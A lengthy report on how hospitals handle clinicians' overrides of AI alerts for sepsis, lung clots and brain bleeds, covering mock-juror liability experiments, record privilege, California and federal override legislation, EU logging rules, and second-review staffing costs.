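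Use of the full set of recommended sepsis treatments rose from around 50% to around 90% in 28 months. In the last year of that period, the median monthly death rate among sepsis patients at four hospitals was 5.29%, compared with an expected 7.75%. The programme had no comparison hospitals, and WellSpan was adjusting its alerts at the same time, including by switching them off just after surgery, when normal recovery can resemble sepsis.

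Remote screening also solves part of the problem of unseen alerts. At WellSpan, doctors and nurses could see an alert only if they had the patient's record open.

A screening nurse can also dismiss a correct alert, and the ward team may never hear of it. Figures from a children's intensive care unit suggest that much depends on the screener. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* reports that bedside nurses completed a second screen for 503 of 895 automated alerts and judged 40 of them (8%) a concern. In a later group of patients, they judged only 12 of 532 (2.2%) a concern. The drop could mean the alerts had become less accurate or the nurses had become more dismissive. To find out, a hospital has to review some of the alerts that screeners reject.

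Screening can also add to the ward's work. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. He said hospital policy requires bedside staff to check each one, which takes them away from sicker patients. Kaiser replied that its tools support clinicians, who make the decisions, and that it continuously tests and monitors the tools. If Mitchell's estimate is right, the share of these alerts that are correct is about twice the best rate Wong and colleagues measured for sepsis alerts, although Kaiser's alerts may also cover other conditions.

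### Who may override

A radiologist who rejects an alert has full authority over her report, but a nurse who doubts a sepsis alert often has to follow a protocol, and a doctor or senior nurse may disagree with her. Two nurses have each described how this can go wrong, though neither nurse's hospital has confirmed the details.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento. She said an alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis and she was sure it had failed to account for his leukaemia. She said hospital rules required her to follow the protocol unless a doctor approved an override, and that she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, which carried a risk of infection, and the test was negative for sepsis.

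UC Davis told the newspaper that its protocols recommend steps such as blood tests but do not require them. It said that nurses should use their judgement and contact the doctor, and that they face no discipline for overriding an algorithm "unless it is something that is blatantly against standards of care". Beebe is a union representative, which may have made her more critical but also means she probably knew the rules better than most. If an experienced nurse believed she needed permission, other nurses may well have believed it too.

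Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, told Scientific American about an elderly woman who arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure and a sepsis flag. The charge nurse, who ran the shift, told him to start intravenous fluids under the protocol. Hart saw a dialysis catheter and warned that the fluid could end up in the woman's lungs because her kidneys could not clear it. He was told again to go ahead and refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital said it could not comment on a specific case and that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

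Hart objected to the treatment that the protocol attached to the alert, but did not dispute that the woman might have sepsis. If he could have recorded only whether he agreed with the alert, the log would have omitted his objection and might even have shown that he accepted the alert. Hospitals should therefore let clinicians accept an alert but decline a particular step, and record the two decisions separately.

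The two accounts also show the difference between an approval rule and a reason rule:

| | Approval rule | Reason rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A doctor or supervisor | The nurse |
| What happens in the meantime | The nurse follows the protocol or waits | The nurse's decision stands |
| What the record contains | Permission, or its absence | The evidence behind the decision |
| Main danger | Harmful or needless treatment when nobody is free to approve an exception | A wrong dismissal stands until someone reads it |

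An approval rule requires clinicians to treat the software's recommendation as correct until a senior person disagrees. Since most sepsis alerts are false, nurses would often have to ask permission to dismiss alerts they were right to doubt. The rule can also cause delays like those in the warfarin trial, where clinicians had to phone a pharmacist.

Even a well-written reason does not help the patient if a nurse wrongly dismisses an alert and the doctor never sees it. UC San Diego's COMPOSER system partly addresses this problem. It notifies the nurse, who decides whether to message the doctor, but the doctor also sees a small blue cross in the patient's record, according to Brooks. A hospital could show the nurse's reason next to such a mark. When a step is risky both to take and to skip, such as giving a large volume of fluid to a dialysis patient, the nurse could pause it, give a reason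 and call the doctor at once.

Medicare's quality measure for sepsis in the US already has a rule about giving reasons: it expects many patients to receive 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight, but accepts less if the doctor documents a reason such as heart or kidney failure. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 66 emergency doctors, which found that doctors respond to feedback on this rule. In one group, a language model checked the doctors' sepsis cases when patients were discharged, and the doctors received an email on each case about what they had missed. The other group received feedback only on the small sample of cases that the hospital reported to Medicare, three to four months later.

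Doctors with prompt feedback met the measure in 82.9% of cases, compared with 70.1% in the other group. Most of the difference came from the fluid requirement, which doctors with prompt feedback failed in 1.7% of cases and the other group failed in 13.2%. But deaths and intensive care admissions did not differ significantly, and the researchers suggest that doctors may just have become better at documenting exemptions. A hospital that judges its rule on override reasons by how many reasons clinicians record could also mistake better documentation for better care.

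Many nurses report having less freedom than either hospital described. In a survey of 1,042 nurses by the union National Nurses United, cited by Becker's Hospital Review, about a quarter said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against their patients' interests. Of those, 17% said they could override the software, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The union campaigns on the issue, and nurses may have misunderstood their hospitals' rules, as UC Davis implied Beebe had.

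Whatever protection the law gives nurses who override alerts, a hospital can remove some of their doubt by stating on the alert which steps are optional, who may decline them and whom to call. It should also tell nurses that they won't be disciplined for a reasonable dismissal that turns out to be wrong. Clinicians quoted by Becker's Hospital Review warned that nurses who expect a penalty for overriding will rely on the software more. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses in Michigan, said that newer nurses already often trust the algorithm over their own observations.

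## Legal exposure, confidentiality and the right to override

A clinician who overrides an AI critical alert may have to answer to her employer and, if the alert was right, to a patient who sues. A US patient who sues for malpractice must show that the care fell below that of a reasonably careful doctor and caused the injury. A jury usually decides cases that reach trial, but most cases settle out of court or take years, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to judge invented cases.

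### How mock jurors judge a rejected alert

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues published the larger of two such experiments in NEJM AI in June 2025. They asked 1,334 people to act as jurors in two lawsuits against radiologists. One radiologist had missed a brain bleed in a stroke patient, and the other had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. One did not mention AI. In the other four, the AI either found the abnormality or missed it too, and the researchers either told participants its error rate or withheld it.

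Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* gives these results for the brain bleed:

| What the mock jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
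| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Jurors blamed the radiologist most when the AI had been right, even though she made the same mistake in every version of the case. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein said that people who knew the AI's error rate were more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly disagreed with it. He suspects that without that information, many people assume AI is more accurate than it is.

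The choice of error rate could therefore matter a great deal in court. A sensitivity of 90% would impress jurors, but the relevant figure for a rejected alert is the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct), which can be far lower. A hospital can provide that figure only if experts have judged a sample of its alerts.

The other experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (Nature Health, March 2026), tested whether the radiologist's way of working also affects blame. Its 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI flagged the CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug, which is dangerous when there is a bleed, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

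Half of the participants read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that she had interpreted it first without the AI and then again with it, and had reached the same wrong conclusion both times. In the single-read group, 106 of 142 people (75%) thought she had failed in her duty to the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) in the double-read group. The gap was 22 percentage points, with a plausible range of 11 to 33.

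The 53% is close to the 56% who blamed a radiologist working without AI in the earlier experiment, which used the same brain-bleed case. A double read may therefore remove most of the extra blame for contradicting a correct AI, though the two figures come from different studies with different participants. The researchers could not tell whether jurors gave credit for the second look or for reaching a conclusion before seeing the AI's.

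A prompt at signing that opens the marked image has both elements, because the radiologist has already reached a conclusion and then looks again. It may offer some legal protection as well as a chance to catch the error. But the jurors in the experiment were told only that the radiologist had interpreted the scan twice, whereas in a real case the hospital's log might record that she closed the marked image after two seconds.

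### Judgements of treatment advice

Studies of treatment advice have reached similar results. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and harmed the patient. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the US and extended it to Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

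Their case concerned the dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision:

| Group | Accepted standard advice | Rejected standard advice |
|---|---|---|
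| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 |

When the AI recommended an unusual dose, accepting and rejecting it received similar ratings. The physicians are the most interesting group because a German court would rely on people like them. They also judged rejection of standard advice more harshly. Even so, all three groups on average rated that rejection above the midpoint of the scale. The researchers excluded more than 40% of participants for not completing the survey or failing attention checks.

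A sepsis alert that recommends a standard treatment resembles the standard-advice case. A nurse who declines to give a dialysis patient the recommended fluids departs from both the software and the usual protocol, and an outsider may not know that her patient was an exception. If she had written down her reason, whoever judges her later could at least see that.

### What the experiments leave out

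Participants answered after reading a short summary, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. The question about the duty of care covered only part of what a patient has to prove. The experiments also can't show how often overrides lead to lawsuits, because they began with a patient who had already been harmed, whereas most overrides are correct.

In both radiology experiments the radiologist was always wrong, and neither included one who accepted a false alert and gave a healthy patient blood thinners. The chemotherapy experiments come closest to testing this, and there jurors were most lenient towards doctors who had followed standard AI advice. If real juries react the same way, a clinician who worries mainly about lawsuits has a reason to accept alerts she doubts. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, told Penn State, "If you disagree with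 AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He added that the resulting caution leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients.

Real trials may be harsher on a radiologist who missed a finding than a written summary suggests. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality and jurors can see it, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. An AI mark on the image points out the abnormality in advance, so jurors would see a circle around the bleed and a record that the radiologist had seen the circle.

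### Whether a written reason helps or hurts

None of these experiments varied whether the doctor had written down a reason, and no published study appears to have tested whether a written reason affects liability. Both sides therefore argue from how malpractice cases work.

In the clinician's favour, the law requires doctors to take reasonable care, not to be right, and a reason written at the time is better evidence of care than a recollection three years later. A note such as "Density unchanged since the 2024 scan" shows that the radiologist looked at the spot and compared it with an older image. If she recorded no reason, the patient's lawyer can suggest that she ignored the alert. The double-read result gives this some indirect support, since jurors were more lenient when they knew the radiologist had done more to check.

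One argument against recording a reason is that it can be used against the clinician in court. The record proves that she saw the alert, and it fixes her explanation before anyone knows what happened to the patient. If she chose "image artefact" from the list and the image has none, the patient's lawyer can easily show the jury that her explanation was false. A careless reason, such as an "x" typed to get past the prompt, would look even worse, especially if the patient died.

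The argument against recording a reason is weaker than it seems, because leaving the reason out rarely hides the alert. The AI result, the time it arrived and any click on it are usually stored. If a clinician writes nothing, the log may show that she opened the alert but not what she thought about it. A short, specific and true reason is probably safer for her than writing nothing.

Requiring a reason also creates a risk for the hospital when staff leave it blank. US courts often let a patient's lawyer use a breach of the hospital's own policy as evidence, though not proof, of negligence. A hospital that expects as many blank answers as the Chicago pilots had should make the reason optional in its written policy, or make it so quick to give that few people skip it.

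Clinicians can reduce their legal risk by writing what they observed and leaving out comments on the software. "No filling defect on thin slices; blur from breathing" would help in court, while "AI wrong again" suggests that the radiologist had stopped looking. A radiologist who is unsure should write that and ask a colleague, since false certainty is hard to defend later.

### Which records a patient's lawyer can obtain

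An override reason recorded in the radiology report, an addendum or the chart is part of the patient's medical record. US privacy law gives patients a right to their records, so they can obtain the reason without suing. Many reports also reach the patient's online account as soon as the doctor signs them, because federal rules prohibit blocking access to health information. A hospital that puts override reasons in its reports should therefore assume that patients will read them.

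Litigants can usually obtain the audit log too, which is the software's record of who opened what and when. In *Gilbert v. Highland Hospital* (2016), for example, a New York judge ordered a hospital to hand over the audit log of a patient's electronic record. Courts would probably treat logs of AI alerts similarly, because hospitals create them in the ordinary course of care.

A second review of an override can be legally protected. Nearly every US state has a peer review law that keeps certain files on the quality of a colleague's care out of malpractice suits, so that doctors will speak frankly. Many of these laws cover only a formally appointed committee and its deliberations. They generally don't cover the facts or records the committee examined, so the patient's lawyer can still obtain the scan, the signed report and the alert.

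Peer review records can also lose their protection in cases under federal law, such as a radiologist's discrimination claim against her hospital, because federal courts have mostly refused to recognise a peer review privilege in such cases. In 2004, Florida voters amended their state constitution to give patients access to records of adverse medical incidents, including many peer review files.

Under the federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can collect safety information in a dedicated system and report it to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that the federal government lists for this purpose. The Act makes that information, and the hospital's analysis within the system, privileged in state and federal courts, with a few exceptions.

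The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act does not cover the patient's medical record, or information that the hospital collects or keeps separately from the safety system. Copying the alert log into the safety system therefore does not protect the original. Courts have disagreed about whether the Act protects records that state law requires a hospital to keep. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not shield adverse-incident records that patients could demand under the state constitution.

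Informal arrangements have the least legal protection. Whether a court would protect emails about discordant cases, such as those in the ED-X programme, depends on the state and on whether the hospital had set up the group as a peer review committee. A text message in which one radiologist tells another that she "blew this one" probably has no protection.

### Where to store reasons, logs and reviews

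The invented log entry for the woman with the missed lung clot combined facts about her care with a judgement about the radiologist. A US hospital would do better to separate them:

| Part of the entry | Where to keep it | Can the patient's lawyer normally obtain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reason given: "breathing artefact" | Radiology report | Yes |
| Alert arrived, opened and dismissed; report signed | System log | Usually |
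| Clot found, doctor called, blood thinner started | Addendum and chart | Yes |
| Whether the miss was understandable, and what the radiologist could learn | Peer review or patient safety file | Often not, depending on the state |

The corrected finding has to go in the patient's chart even though it shows that the original report was wrong. Keeping it only in a protected file could deprive her of treatment, and a hospital that knew about a clot and didn't tell her would face a much worse lawsuit than a hospital that missed the clot.

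A hospital that places all its second-review results in a protected file may also be unable to use them in its own defence. It would then have to get the error rates that made mock jurors more lenient from another source, such as the manufacturer's studies. A hospital can instead run an ordinary quality check on a random sample of alerts, publish the share that are correct and keep the discussion of individual radiologists in the protected file. It should settle this with a lawyer before the first case, because a file does not usually become privileged later.

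Logging every disagreement between clinicians and the AI but reviewing only some of them is sensible for other reasons, but it creates a legal problem. Suppose a patient dies of a clot that the AI flagged, and the log shows that the hospital knew of the disagreement for six weeks and never reviewed it. A written rule explaining which cases go to a reviewer, and why, would not rule out liability, but it would be easier to defend than an unexplained backlog.

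Hospitals also need a rule for how long to keep alert logs. In its practice parameter, the American College of Radiology advises against permanently storing AI output that the radiologist left out of the report, but patients often have two or three years to sue, and children usually longer. A hospital that deletes alert logs after a few months may lose evidence that an alert arrived too late for the radiologist to see. Once it expects a lawsuit, it must stop deleting relevant records, or a court may penalise it.

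### California's vetoed bill and its new laws

Nurses' unions have pressed for a legal right to override. The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 2575, which the legislature passed on 31 August 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September (GovBuddy, *AB 2575*, 2026).

The bill had two main parts. One would have barred employers from retaliating against workers providing direct patient care "based solely on" their decision to override an AI system or to rely on it. Workers could have complained about retaliation to the state's Labor Commissioner. They would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written policies, except policies that required them to defer to the AI. A hospital could therefore probably have required a reason for each override and disciplined a nurse who refused to give one.

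The other part would have stopped companies and institutions that develop, select or deploy such systems from arguing, when sued, that a clinician's failure to override a bad output broke the chain of responsibility. National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* described this as preventing companies from scapegoating the health worker. Because of the veto, a vendor in California can still try that argument. A clinician can therefore be blamed for overriding a correct alert or for failing to override a false one.

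In the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter dated 18 August, a coalition of hospitals, physicians and insurers argued that the bill would expose employers to liability for responding to a clinician's error with peer review or discipline. Legislators amended the bill three times after that letter. The final text let the Labor Commissioner consider other reasons for the employer's action, such as a failure to meet the standard of care, so the objection applies less well to that version. A second review that ended in a corrected report and a teaching session would have been hard to call retaliation.

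According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), Newsom called the "solely" standard impractical and noted that the Labor Commissioner lacks the medical expertise to judge clinical care. The standard is hard to apply because employers usually punish an override only when it went badly, and can then cite the harm as their reason. Newsom supported the bill's aims and urged the legislature to return to the subject.

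He signed three other bills that affect override schemes:

| Law | Takes effect | What it means for an override scheme |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1979 | 1 January 2027 | Hospitals must take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when AI informs care |
| SB 503 | 1 January 2027 | Hospitals must monitor AI systems' effects and take reasonable steps against biased results |
| SB 947 | 1 July 2027 | Employers can't discipline or dismiss anyone on software output alone |

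AB 1979 comes closest to a right to override. It requires that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979*, 2026). A rule that makes a nurse follow a sepsis protocol until a doctor approves an exception may conflict with that duty, although the law does not define "reasonable steps" and a nurse's judgement counts only within her scope of practice. The law also lacks the protection against retaliation that AB 2575 would have added. State licensing boards enforce it, and the Medical Board of California or its osteopathic counterpart handles violations by physicians, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026).

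Under SB 947, a manager would need other evidence, such as a colleague's review of the cases, before acting on a software ranking of clinicians by how often they reject alerts. SB 503 would give hospitals good reason to compare missed and false alerts across patient groups, and a second-review log that includes age, sex and race would be a natural source of data.

### The federal Right to Override Act

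Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* in the U.S. Senate on 9 October 2025, and it went to the health committee. It has not become law, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. It is still useful as a draft of what a national rule might require, because it covers override records in more detail than the California bill did.

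The U.S. Senate's bill defines an override as a decision contrary to the system's output, and it covers both systems based on clinical guidelines and systems that learn from data. Employers would have to let clinicians override in good time whenever the clinician judged it appropriate for the patient. They would also have to train staff in how and when to override, and set up a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers.

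An employer could not take adverse action against a clinician for such an override, including discipline, retaliatory investigations and poor performance reviews. The test is what the clinician judged at the time, so an honest mistake would seem to be protected, and a written reason would be her best evidence of that judgement. The Labor Department could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation, or $769,870 for repeat violations, and the clinician could also sue.

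The bill would also forbid employers to share override data about a named clinician, or about a group small enough for others to work out who is in it. Override data would include audit logs and any record of whether a clinician followed the AI. This could complicate second review, because sending a colleague a case where the first radiologist and the AI disagreed, with that radiologist's name on it, might count as sharing. A hospital could hide the name from the reviewer and have software return the case to the first radiologist. The hospital could still review the AI's performance.

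The ban does not apply to civil, criminal and administrative cases involving malpractice, negligence or a violation of any law. A clinician's override record would therefore be kept from her colleagues but still be available to the lawyer of a patient who sued her. The bill would relieve nurses' fear of a bad appraisal but not radiologists' fear of a lawsuit.

### Record-keeping rules in the EU and the US

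The EU's AI Act treats most AI that diagnoses or triages patients as high-risk, because it is medical-device software that needs an outside body's approval. Manufacturers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output and are aware of automation bias. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

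The systems must also record events automatically. Hospitals must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. The Act does not require clinicians to give a reason for an override, and a reason entered in a separate program may not be part of the log. Six months is far shorter than the time many patients have to sue.

Under the EU Act as adopted in 2024, these duties would apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so a hospital should check the amended text before setting its timetable. Data protection law already applies. An override log contains personal data about both the clinician and the patient, so a European hospital needs a legal basis for keeping it, a limit on who can see it and a date for deleting it.

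US rules on alert feedback apply to the companies that make electronic health records. Hospitals need a federally certified record system to receive some Medicare payments, and since the start of 2025 certification has required systems to meet a criterion on "decision support interventions". The system must let users give electronic feedback on certain alerts, and it must be able to export that feedback with the alert, the action taken, the user, the date and the location.

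But this feedback requirement covers only "evidence-based" interventions, such as drug-interaction warnings. For predictive interventions, which include AI models such as sepsis scores, the criterion instead requires information about how developers built and tested the model. Image archives and AI viewers are usually outside the certified record system. In December 2025, the health department also proposed loosening the certification rules, including parts of this criterion.

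A hospital buying an AI alert therefore can't rely on certification to ensure it gets an override log. The contract has to require a log that includes the clinician's reasons, and a way to export it if the hospital changes vendor. It should also state who may see the log, since a manufacturer that receives it to improve the software may also be subpoenaed for it.

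## Costs, staffing and checking that the scheme works

The cost of second review depends mainly on the number of cases, the time each one takes and the cost of reviewers' time. Northwell's counts are a realistic basis for a budget. In 32,501 scans there were about 720 disagreements, including about 180 where only the AI had reported a clot. In 26 of those, the clot was real.

### A worked budget

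If each review takes ten minutes, all 720 cases would take 120 hours. The 180 AI-only cases would take 30 hours, or about 70 minutes for each missed clot.

The ten-minute figure is an assumption, but it is close to measured reading times. In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence for pulmonary embolism detection on CTPA*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) timed radiologists in Wuhan reading the lung scans of 50 patients with clots. Trainees averaged 620 seconds per scan without AI, and radiologists with five years' experience of chest CT averaged 367 seconds with it. At those speeds, the 180 reviews would take between 18 and 31 hours, or 42 to 72 minutes per missed clot. These patients had nearly nine clots each, so checking one marked spot should be quicker, but a reviewer also has to read the report and record a ruling.

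Reviewing is only part of the work. This budget covers 18 months at Northwell's volume, and all of the times in it are assumptions:

| Task | Time | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Review 180 AI-only cases | 10 minutes each | 30 |
| Call the doctor, correct the report and discuss the case, for 26 missed clots | 30 minutes each | 13 |
| Answer a prompt on 180 reports that contradict an alert | 1 minute each | 3 |
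| Review 200 random scans on which the AI and the radiologist agreed | 10 minutes each | 33 |
| Hold a monthly meeting of three people | 1 hour each | 54 |
| **Total** | | **133** |

The scheme takes about seven hours a month in total, or five hours per missed clot found. Two-thirds of that time goes to the meetings and the random sample, which take about as long in a small hospital as in a large one. A hospital with a tenth of Northwell's scans would spend about 92 hours to find two or three clots, or roughly 35 hours each. Small hospitals should therefore share a scheme.

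*Evolution of universal review and disclosure of MRI reports to research participants* gives a rough price for the reviewers' time. It describes radiologists' brief checks of MRI scans done for research, which cost about $23 each and took less than five minutes on average. The radiologist's time made up 70% of that cost, which works out to at least $190 an hour, so the 133 hours would cost about $25,000, or just under $1,000 per missed clot. Radiologists' pay has probably risen since, but not everyone at the meetings has to be a radiologist.

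The hospital must also pay for software that reads the reports, sends cases to reviewers and stores the log. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) cites a study in which drug alerts cost $252 to $518 each to build, plus 10% to 20% of that each year to maintain. A second-review system is more complex and will probably cost much more, so a hospital should get quotes before setting its budget.

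In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, clinicians took 53 seconds to complete a screening alert and 52 seconds to postpone it, which is close to the one minute allowed for each prompt. Sepsis alerts are far more frequent than lung-clot alerts. If clinicians dismissed 50 sepsis alerts a day, as estimated above for three Boston-area hospitals, 53-second prompts would take about 270 hours a year.

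Some clinicians will also open the chart before they answer. In *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, primary care doctors averaged 106 seconds on alerts that led them to look at the patient's record and 26 seconds on the others. The extra time may be worthwhile if it makes a clinician reconsider a wrong dismissal.

False alarms can also lead to unnecessary tests. If reviewers requested a repeat scan for one in ten of Northwell's 154 false flags, about 15 patients would have a scan they didn't need. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely, and some said that false alarms led to extra consultations, which add to colleagues' work. A hospital can measure this extra work if it logs every test and consultation that follows a flag.

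In the other 540 or so disagreements, only the radiologist had reported a clot. Reviewing these would take another 90 hours, or about 100 minutes of review for each of the 55 or so reported clots that Northwell's specialists could not confirm.

### What a less accurate alert costs

Second review takes much more staff time when most alerts are false. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) describes brain-bleed software with a positive predictive value of 21%. In 14 months it flagged 4,464 head scans on which the radiologist reported no bleed. Radiologists took about a minute longer to read these than unflagged scans without a bleed, which adds up to 77 hours, not counting any time for override prompts or second reviews. Some of the extra time may have had other causes, since calcium or a patient's movement can both trigger a false flag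 and make a scan harder to read.

At the same rate, 32,501 scans would produce about 2,490 flags for review, or 415 hours' work at ten minutes each. The study treated the radiologist's report as correct, so it can't show how many of the flags were missed bleeds. In the Yale study, radiologists missed about 2% of bleeds. In *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies*, their reports missed 29 of 267, or 11%. The table uses both rates and assumes that the software finds missed bleeds as often as it finds others:

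| | Lung-clot alert at Northwell | Bleed alert, radiologists miss 2% | Bleed alert, radiologists miss 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases to review | 180 | 2,490 | 2,490 |
| Hours at 10 minutes each | 30 | 415 | 415 |
| Missed findings caught | 26 | 14 | 81 |
| Reviewer's time for each | 70 minutes | 30 hours | 5 hours |

The true yield for bleeds is probably lower, because the bleeds radiologists miss tend to be faint and harder for software to find too.

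A quick first look would reduce review time. If reviewers could settle nine cases in ten within a minute and spent ten more minutes on the rest, the 415 hours would fall to about 83. That speed is plausible, since reporters in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* said they dismissed most false positives rapidly. Someone should still re-read a sample of the cases that reviewers dismissed quickly.

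### How the cost compares with double reading and random peer review

*Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* reports that having two people read every breast-screening image cost €1,318,968, compared with €1,135,445 for one reader. The second reading found 11 more cancers for the extra €183,523, or about €16,700 each. Second review of lung-clot alerts looks far cheaper, mainly because the AI selects 180 scans out of 32,501. However, the $1,000 estimate leaves out the cost of the software, and finding a small clot may help a patient much less than finding an early cancer.

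Random peer review finds few errors. Radiologists at a Canadian practice reviewed 1,705 randomly chosen reports and found ten clinically significant discrepancies, about one in 170 (O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski, 2013, *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*). Some of the ten seem minor, such as an unreported calcified lesion that had not changed.

Double reading of CT scans finds disagreements but rarely changes treatment. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology*, a systematic review, cites a study of abdominal scans in which the two readers differed on 17% of scans, but treatment changed for only 3%. That is about 33 second readings per changed treatment, compared with seven reviews per missed clot at Northwell. These figures aren't equivalent because a confirmed clot doesn't always change treatment. A hospital that records treatment changes could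 make a fairer comparison.

### Staffing the reviews

With about ten AI-only cases a month, a hospital system like Northwell would not need to hire reviewers. But someone has to be available to review cases every day, because a weekly review may come too late for the patient. The simplest arrangement is to add the reviews to the duties of a radiologist already on shift.

Reviews that come on top of other work often don't get done. In the Canadian practice, radiologists never completed 24% of the reviews the software assigned, and individual completion rates ranged from 26% to 100%. A hospital should give reviewers protected time and reassign overdue cases to a colleague. *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (Modi, 2026) argues that hospitals add to burnout when they introduce AI without removing other tasks, and the same applies to reviewing AI.

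Nobody should review their own reports. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* describes a British teleradiology company that followed this rule with a pool of 30 auditing radiologists. The auditors chose their cases from a shared list, partly based on which clients' systems they could log into. Having software assign the cases is better, since reviewers who choose their own may avoid the difficult ones.

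### Other ways to use the time

Raising the alert threshold costs almost nothing and shortens the review list. Suppose a higher threshold removes 60 of the 180 AI-only flags, including 3 of the 26 missed clots. Reviewers save ten hours, or 200 minutes for each clot they no longer find. That may be a reasonable trade if they have a better use for the time. If the higher threshold applies only to second review, the first radiologist still sees the same alerts as before.

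Retiring a poor alert saves clinicians and reviewers time, but hospitals find it hard to do. Khan and Schnipper interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston about pop-up alerts. The technical team met monthly to discuss alerts that clinicians accepted 1% of the time or less, yet the hospital retired at most two alerts a month out of thousands. The committees that had asked for the alerts were reluctant to give them up.

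Some alerts also exist to satisfy regulators. Al Wahsh and colleagues found that eight alerts accounted for 40% of overrides at the Mayo Clinic, and their expert panel attributed four of them to regulatory requirements. AI alerts will be easier to retire if the hospital sets an end date for each one at the start and renews it only when its sponsors can show what it has caught.

Clinicians' opinions alone are not a good basis for retiring an alert. In Del Gaizo's survey, only 29% of the radiologists recommended keeping the brain-bleed tool, but 35% said it reduced their risk of overlooking a subtle bleed on a busy shift. A hospital could instead hide such an alert from the first radiologist and use it only for second review. That would save the extra minute on each false flag, but the review list would be just as long, and missed bleeds would be found only after the report had gone out.

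Reviewing random scans on which the AI and the radiologist agreed finds few errors. In a lung-screening trial in Yorkshire, reviewers judged 1% of randomly selected negative scans unsatisfactory. At that rate, 30 hours of random review would find about two errors, compared with 26 missed clots from the scans that only the AI flagged. Random review is still worth some time because it can find errors that both the AI and the radiologist missed.

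Small samples can't rule out many shared misses. For *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, radiologists at a London hospital trust reviewed all 93 scans that the software marked positive and 107 of the 4,949 it marked negative. They chose that sample size partly because of staff shortages and lack of funding. Even if a sample of 107 contained no missed clots, the true rate could be nearly 3%, or about 140 missed clots among the 4,949 scans. A hospital should therefore combine its random samples over several quarters before drawing conclusions.

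### Measures to track and signs of failure

A hospital should track how the scheme works as well as how accurate the AI is. These measures cover the most likely failures:

| Measure | Warning sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded reasons | One code or phrase takes over, and the images contradict it | Clinicians are clicking past the prompt |
| Override rate and accuracy | Overrides fall, but clinicians accept more false alerts | Automation bias |
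| Reviewers' rulings | One reviewer nearly always backs the same side | Bias, or too many trivial cases |
| Time from the wrong report to the call and to the addendum | Delays grow | Too few reviewers, or unresolved disputes |
| Share of assigned reviews completed | The share falls | No protected time |
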